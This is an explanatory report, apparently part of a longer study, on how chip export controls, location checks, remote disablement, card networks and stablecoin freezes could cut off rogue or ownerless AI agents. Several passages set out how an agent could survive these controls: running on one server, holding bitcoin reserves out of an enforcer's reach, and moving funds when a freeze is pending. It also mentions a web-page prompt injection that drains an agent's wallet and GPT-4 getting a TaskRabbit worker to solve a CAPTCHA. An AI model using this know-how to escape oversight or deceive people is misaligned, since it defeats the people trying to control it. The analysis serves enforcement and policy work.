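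- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, including ASML's, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track chips or monitor inventories after sale.

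None of them was law as of 5 December. Shortly before the chairman agreed, the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of such measures passing at as much as 65 percent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

### A sold chip keeps working

Unlike a bank that closes an account, a chipmaker that refuses a sale does nothing to the chips the customer already has. Export controls therefore act on how fast a country's computing capacity grows. If *S* is the number of chips in a country, *F* the number it adds in a year and *d* the share that wear out or become obsolete, then

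$$S_{t+1} = (1-d)\,S_t + F_t$$

Suppose a country has 1 million chips, and each year it retires 15 percent of its stock and adds 500,000 new chips. After three years it has about 1.9 million. If an enforcer stops all new supply, the country has about 614,000, roughly two thirds less. That could seriously hinder a company that wants to train a leading model, but an operator whose agent runs on one server only needs to keep that server working.

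The cut would also make chips scarcer and so raise the cost of inference. This could shut down an agent that earns barely enough to cover its bills, but it would also price out lawful users with small budgets.

### How much hardware an agent needs

A model's parameters have to be in the chips' memory while it runs. The memory a server needs is approximately

$$M = N \times b + T \times k$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes used to store each one, *T* the number of tokens the server is keeping track of across all its tasks, and *k* the memory each token takes up. The first term covers the model and the second its working memory. Operators often compress parameters to half a byte each, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up

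$$10^{12} \times 0.5 = 500 \text{ GB}$$

A standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 GB of memory (80 GB per chip), which leaves 140 GB for working memory. Each token takes about 70 kilobytes in an efficient design such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. A task with 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel, would need 7 GB, so the server could handle about 20 such tasks at once.

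In practice, some of a model's parameters need more than half a byte even after compression. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has about a trillion parameters and takes up nearly 600 GB, which leaves room for only about five of these long tasks. But eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, enough for a compressed model of 2 trillion parameters. Smaller models need much less. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, runs on a single 80 GB chip.

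One server can support many agents because they share the same copy of the model. Suppose it processes 5,000 tokens a second, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. That is 432 million tokens a day, enough for 43 agents with the heavy workload assumed earlier, 10 million tokens a day each. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the server costs $480 a day, or about $11 per agent.

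Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, equivalent to almost 1.9 million servers with eight H100s each. The comparison is rough because newer chips differ in memory as well as speed, but an enforcer would have to control nearly all of this stock to deny an operator one server. Even the threshold in the November rule, about 760 H100s, equals roughly 95 such servers.

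Chip limits that seem strict for training can therefore be almost irrelevant to agents. One proposal that Ansari reviews would limit chips to exchanging less than one gigabyte of data a second with chips outside their approved group. This could make it harder to link thousands of chips for training, though developers are finding ways to train with slower connections. But a model that fits within one approved group would run as before.

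### Smuggled and Chinese chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the trade reporters and investigators discover. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* calculated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

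Ansari cites other experts' assessment that chip diversion is small and insignificant, but that judgement is about the country's total computing capacity. Even 10,000 diverted chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers that could run agents.

Prosecutions confirm that large shipments take place. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC. At an assumed price of $300,000 per server, that would be more than 8,000 servers.

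EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China.

China also makes its own accelerators. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The American forecast came from a government that wants its controls to look effective, and Huawei may not have met its plan. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and have had trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory.

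A supply of 200,000 910C chips is small for a country that wants to compete in training the best models. But each chip has 128 GB of memory, so that supply could fill 25,000 servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model. Stricter export controls may also increase the supply over time. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study that finds very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival country's own development.

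### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would let an enforcer keep some control over a chip after its sale. Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware-level measures on a four-point scale. Measures rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and those rated "speculative" have no clear way to be built.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | What it could do about an agent on one server |
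|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Show who was supposed to have the chips |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Show roughly where the chips are |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Requires R&D | Show how hard the chips work, but not for whom |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Stop all work on the chips |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D, speculative politically | Stop all work on the chips from abroad |

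A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time taken, *t*. The chip can be no farther away than

$$D = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip licensed for Singapore answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

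A slow answer proves much less, since a busy network could also have caused the delay. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

A study that Ansari cites estimates that the network of several dozen servers needed for the check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. H100s already have secure hardware that could sign the responses. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip respond faster by relaying the signal, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in a decoy in Singapore.

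Nvidia has begun to use a version of this method. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether they are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia gave no starting date, and the requirement does nothing about chips that smugglers already have.

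The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal duty. As its sponsors drafted it, exporters could comply through inspections, written statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters because a smuggler can lie in a written statement more easily than it can fake a signed location signal.

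The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia and AMD, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. It also fears that they would reduce American companies' export sales. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's own tracking requirement has since made it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible.

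Three companies that develop tracking or security technology told Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. They acknowledged that they would profit from the law.

A location check gives an enforcer pursuing an agent some information but no way to cut off the agent's access to chips. It may show that a server licensed for Malaysia is now in China, but it does not show what the server is running, and the server keeps working after the enforcer finds out.

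### Switching chips off from a distance

Remote disablement would make a chip more like a bank account, because its owner would need continuing permission to use it. In the most detailed design Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control an essential function. Each circuit has an allowance of work that shrinks as the chip runs, and it needs a signed licence to renew that allowance. If the licence does not arrive, the circuits introduce faults and the chip stops working. In another design, the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed.

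The circuits would take up little space on the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Protecting them is harder, because someone who has the chip can open it, probe it or disrupt its power supply. Ansari thinks each circuit may need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add this protection.

Ansari argues that protection does not have to be perfect, because even a government could hardly afford to modify thousands of chips one by one. This argument is good when the target wants to train a large model, but weaker when an operator needs only eight chips. Most operators would still lack the equipment and skill to alter them.

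Developing chips that can be disabled remotely could take 18 months to 4 years, and it could take another 4 years for enough of them to come into use. If work began now, remote disablement would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034, but the millions of chips already sold would still lack this feature.

Buyers have good reason to object. A hospital or bank that bought such chips would depend on a foreign government's permission to keep them running, and a hacker who obtained the licensing keys might be able to shut down many data centres at once. Nvidia publicly rejected "kill switches" and backdoors in August 2025, days after Chinese officials summoned it over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. It denied that its chips had backdoors, but even the suspicion could help Huawei win customers.

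Some proposals would require several governments to approve a shutdown. This could reassure buyers, but it would make it harder to act quickly against an agent, and nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The threat of a shutdown would also be hard to carry out against a large data centre, because switching off its chips would stop every customer's work along with the agent's. China could respond to a shutdown of chips on its territory by withholding rare earths, as it has in earlier trade disputes.

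## Payment systems as a control on AI agents

An AI agent can move to a new host or switch to another model, but it has to pay whichever suppliers it chooses. A control on payments could therefore affect all of its purchases at once. How strong that control is depends on how the agent pays. A card network can refuse individual payments, and the issuer of a dollar token can freeze a balance, but some tokens have no issuer that could do this.

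### What an agent has to buy

AI agents' largest purchase is usually inference, the work of running an AI model. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency payments, on what agents buy through one popular payment system. Inference ranked first, followed by data and search services, and 87 percent of payments were for 10 cents or less.

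Agents also buy more ordinary things for businesses. In an example from Mastercard, a coffee shop asks an agent to get it online. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, written content, a domain name and web hosting, and the shop approves a budget for all of them.

AI agents still need people for some tasks. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out. An agent that regularly hires people has to pay them in a form they can spend, usually money in a bank account.

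### Cards tied to a person and an agent

Visa and Mastercard have both built schemes that tie an agent's payments to a verified cardholder. They rely on tokens, which here means substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions. Visa describes a purchase of shoes that goes roughly like this:

1. The customer adds her card to the agent. Her bank confirms her identity, and she creates a passkey, a secret stored on her own device.
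2. Visa issues a token that only this agent can use, and only for her purchases.
3. She chooses the shoes and approves the purchase with her passkey.
4. The agent asks Visa for payment details that are good for that amount at that shop.
5. When the shop requests the money, Visa checks that the request matches both the payment details and her instruction.

The customer can change or cancel her instruction. Visa (2026) announced in June that it would bring its payment system to OpenAI's products, with spending limits, restrictions on types of merchant and approval requirements. Mastercard's similar system, Agent Pay, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay (Mastercard, 2025). By November 2025 it covered all US Mastercard cardholders, according to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*.

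A payment network can cut off an agent more precisely than it can cut off a merchant. Each token belongs to one agent and one customer, so cancelling it doesn't affect the customer's card or other agents. Visa can also act against an agent at all participating shops at once. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which Visa vets each agent and gives it a secret key for signing its visits to online shops, which check the signature against Visa's registry. If Visa removed the agent's key, shops that use the registry would stop recognising the agent, whatever country it ran in.

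These controls work on agents whose makers want to join the schemes. An agent outside them can type an ordinary card number into a checkout page, and the payment may look like any other online purchase. The bank that issued the card still knows who holds it, which helps an enforcer find a careless owner of an agent, but helps much less if the card is stolen or lent. An agent with no owner has nobody for a bank to identify, so it would need a stolen or borrowed card, or another way to pay.

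The schemes also give the networks power over lawful agents. VentureBeat points out that Visa decides which agents merchants can easily trust, but did not disclose its detailed criteria or how many agents it had approved. A small developer could lose most of its customers if Visa turned it down, and politicians could press Visa to exclude an unpopular developer, as they did with WikiLeaks. Visa also did not explain who would bear the loss if an approved agent bought something its user had not authorised.

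Until recently, cards were impractical for an agent's smallest purchases because the fee on a 3-cent payment could exceed 3 cents. Mastercard (2026) introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 to handle payments of less than a cent. The agent gives each supplier signed vouchers within an approved limit, and the supplier later submits them together for settlement by card, bank account or stablecoin. If the service succeeds, some purchases that now happen outside the card networks will come under the networks' rules.

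### An x402 payment from wallet to wallet

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Its owner controls it through a wallet, software that stores a secret key. Whoever has the key can sign transfers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A person or a program can create a wallet in seconds without giving a name.

The American crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 so that software could pay this way as it browses. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response that the web's designers had reserved for future use in the 1990s. Suppose that an agent wants to buy a weather forecast for 2 cents:

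1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The seller's server replies with the 402 code, a price, a wallet address and the token it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for 2 cents, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a business that processes these payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
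5. The token's program on the blockchain moves 2 cents from the agent's balance to the seller's, and the seller sends the forecast.

No bank takes part in the transfer, and the dollars that back the token stay where they are. Nobody has to approve the purchase. The two businesses that could interfere are the facilitator and the token's issuer.

The facilitator is the easier chokepoint to replace, although it looks like the better one. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that one facilitator handled 64 percent of payments on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase. But they identified 30 facilitators, and network fees on nearly 137 million payments totaled only about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent per payment. An agent could pay that fee itself if a seller let it submit its own transfers. The leading facilitator is in a similar position to the registrar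 that sold so many spammers their domain names.

The issuer is currently harder to avoid. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study by the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6 percent of the money moving through x402 was in one stablecoin, USDC.

### Where responsibility gets lost

A completed payment shows that someone had the right key. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides a payment into four stages and finds a weakness in each.

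| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent finds a seller and learns its terms | The seller may be an impostor, and few systems check whether it is under sanctions |
| Authorisation | The wallet checks the payment against the owner's rules | Many small payments can each pass the rules and together exceed what the owner intended |
| Execution | The money moves | The seller gets paid even if it delivers nothing |
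| Accounting | The ledger records the transfer | The record does not show why the agent paid or who caused it to |

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends the attacker $40 in 400 payments of 10 cents. Every payment has a valid signature and is within the owner's limit for a single purchase. The owner did not want the payments, the agent's developer did not write the instructions, and the ledger shows only two addresses. A card customer could dispute the charges, but a stablecoin transfer is normally final.

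The law of agency deals with similar problems when one person acts for another. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a third party needs to know whom an agent is acting for, partly so that it can decide whether to do business with that person. The law can also penalize a human agent for exceeding their authority. Software cannot suffer a penalty, so an enforcer has to find the person behind it, but x402 does not require anyone to name that person.

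Existing monitoring does not help much. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to trigger most alerts based on value, but so frequent that they repeatedly trigger most alerts based on the number of payments. Some agents appear in public registries with a declared owner, but registration is voluntary and nobody verifies the declaration. The seller may know more, since its server receives the agent's request and internet address.

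### How much agents really spend

Most of the payments behind x402's impressive headline figures are not purchases from independent sellers. Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, and traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went.

| Type of payment | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Provably fictitious, such as a wallet paying itself | 29.0 million | $23.9 million |
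| Between wallets in one linked group | 87.2 million | $7.4 million |
| To someone outside any known group | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| **Total** | **136.7 million** | **$44.1 million** |

Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. In another case, 337 wallets with the same funder made almost 32 million payments to one address, which sent 98 percent of the money back to the funder. Such traffic costs its organisers almost nothing because the facilitators pay the fees.

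Some payments within linked groups may be real business, such as those handled by a company that manages wallets for many customers, and payments outside them may still be tests. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent payers to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. They estimate genuine commerce at between that figure and $20.3 million.

Even a genuine purchase may come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that on the blockchain an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer authorised by signature. Hodge therefore looked for behaviour that suggests an agent, such as paying varied prices. He started with $52.7 million in payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. About $150,000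 to $1.9 million of that, or 0.6 to 7.5 percent, appeared to come from agents. The test may miss agents that buy one service repeatedly at a fixed price.

Hodge estimates that agents currently spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. That would keep only about 15 to 33 agents running at the $11 a day estimated earlier for a busy agent's share of a server. Most agents must therefore get their computing another way, presumably through accounts that people or companies pay for.

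### Freezing a stablecoin

Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can add an address to a blacklist in the token's program, which then rejects transfers to or from that address. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can freeze its own tokens in the same way. It can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to a government. Both companies can use these powers without knowing where the wallet's owner lives.

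Freezing a wallet costs a stablecoin issuer much less than closing an account costs a bank, because the issuer keeps the dollars behind the frozen tokens, and the interest on those dollars, until someone has a right to redeem the tokens. A fairly weak threat from an enforcer should therefore be enough to make an issuer freeze a wallet.

According to the analytics firm AMLBot, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, while Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses. Tether often acts on a police request, but Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. Agents on x402 mostly use the token issued by Circle, which is slower to freeze funds.

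A freeze can succeed where a sanctions listing has failed. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. On 6 March 2025 it suspended its services and said that Tether had blocked wallets containing more than 2.5 billion roubles, or about $28 million. The freeze was only part of the pressure on Garantex, because American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites at about the same time. The US Treasury later said that Garantex's staff had created a successor, Grinex, and that customers had recovered money through a rouble-backed token. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues that token, so Tether cannot freeze it.

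Owners can also move their money before a freeze takes effect. AMLBot reported in 2025 that Tether's procedure made some pending freezes visible on the blockchain, and that about $78 million left the targeted addresses before they were frozen. An agent could watch for pending freezes at all hours and react within seconds.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, turns much of this practice into a legal duty. It takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. An American issuer must:

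- hold at least a dollar in cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens;
- run anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes, and verify the identity of its account holders;
- be technically able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions;
- obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer.

Exchanges serving Americans may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless the issuer can obey such orders and does. This gives a foreign company a reason to cooperate even if no American officer can enter its offices. But the identification duty mainly covers people who deal with the issuer directly, and an agent that receives and spends tokens through other wallets may never open an account with the issuer.

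Issuers also depend on banks and dollar assets. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves. The token's price briefly fell below 90 cents and recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Tether has its headquarters in El Salvador but keeps more than $100 billion in US government debt, so the US government can put pressure on it through those reserves, much as it does with foreign banks through their New York accounts. A threat to seize the reserves is hard to carry out because it would hurt millions of innocent holders, whereas a demand to freeze one wallet would not.

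### Tokens and programs that no company controls

Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could freeze a balance. Their ledgers are public, however, so an enforcer can often trace payments. Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, makes tracing harder. Users deposit equal amounts of ether into a common pool, and each receives a secret code. A user can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by submitting a mathematical proof that the code matches one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

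OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying among other things that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could own, change or disable the Tornado Cash programs at issue. They would keep running for anyone who used them, whatever OFAC ordered. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025.

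The ruling does not protect the people involved with such a program. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The ruling also does not cover programs that somebody can still change. An ownerless copy of an AI agent might raise a similar question about property, but unlike Tornado Cash, which runs on every computer that maintains the Ethereum ledger, it runs on a particular server, whose owner can turn it off.

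An AI agent's cryptocurrency becomes easier to control when the agent buys something priced in dollars. Some web hosts take bitcoin, but they pay their staff and electricity bills in bank money, so they have to sell it. Large exchanges verify their customers and use tracing software to look for funds from suspicious addresses, so an exchange may question or refuse coins that a host accepted from an agent. This puts pressure on the host, which can be identified and located. An agent can avoid this control as long as its suppliers can pay their own suppliers in the same cryptocurrency, but few businesses can cover all their costs that way.

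### Which agents would feel a cut-off

The case for controlling payments is that an agent needs money to replace any other input it loses. For example, an agent that loses its host can move to another only if it can pay. Nearly all x402 spending also uses a token issued by one American company, so US authorities can reach a much larger share of this small market than of cloud computing.

That share is a poor guide to how hard USDC would be to replace. Under the earlier cost formula, losing the suppliers of 99.6 percent of a market triples the cost of an input if the elasticity *e* is 6, but raises it by only about a third if *e* is 20. Nobody has measured *e* for stablecoins. It may well be high, because software can exchange one token for another in seconds and sellers can easily accept several. Agents use USDC because it is convenient, and a campaign of freezes would make it less convenient.

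A freeze also takes only the money in the wallets the enforcer has found. An agent with no sponsor survives an interruption if

$$R \geq d \times c$$

where *R* is the money it keeps out of the enforcer's reach, *c* is its daily cost and *d* is the number of days until it can receive payments again. At $11 a day, $154 in bitcoin would carry an agent through two weeks, provided that its host accepts bitcoin. An operation that rents 100 eight-chip servers at $480 a day each would need $672,000. Payment controls are therefore a greater danger to an agent that is trying to grow than to one that merely wants to keep running.

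Payment controls have little effect on an agent whose owner is willing to pay its bills. The owner can pay the host and the model provider by card, like any other customer, and the agent may never hold any money. A year of computing at $11 a day costs about $4,000, which the owner could pay in advance. Freezing the agent's wallet would accomplish very little, but the card payment leads to a bank that knows the owner's name. The model provider's records can also identify the owner if an enforcer has traced the agent to an account. Because so few agents seem to fund themselves, payment systems are currently more useful for finding owners than for cutting off agents' money.
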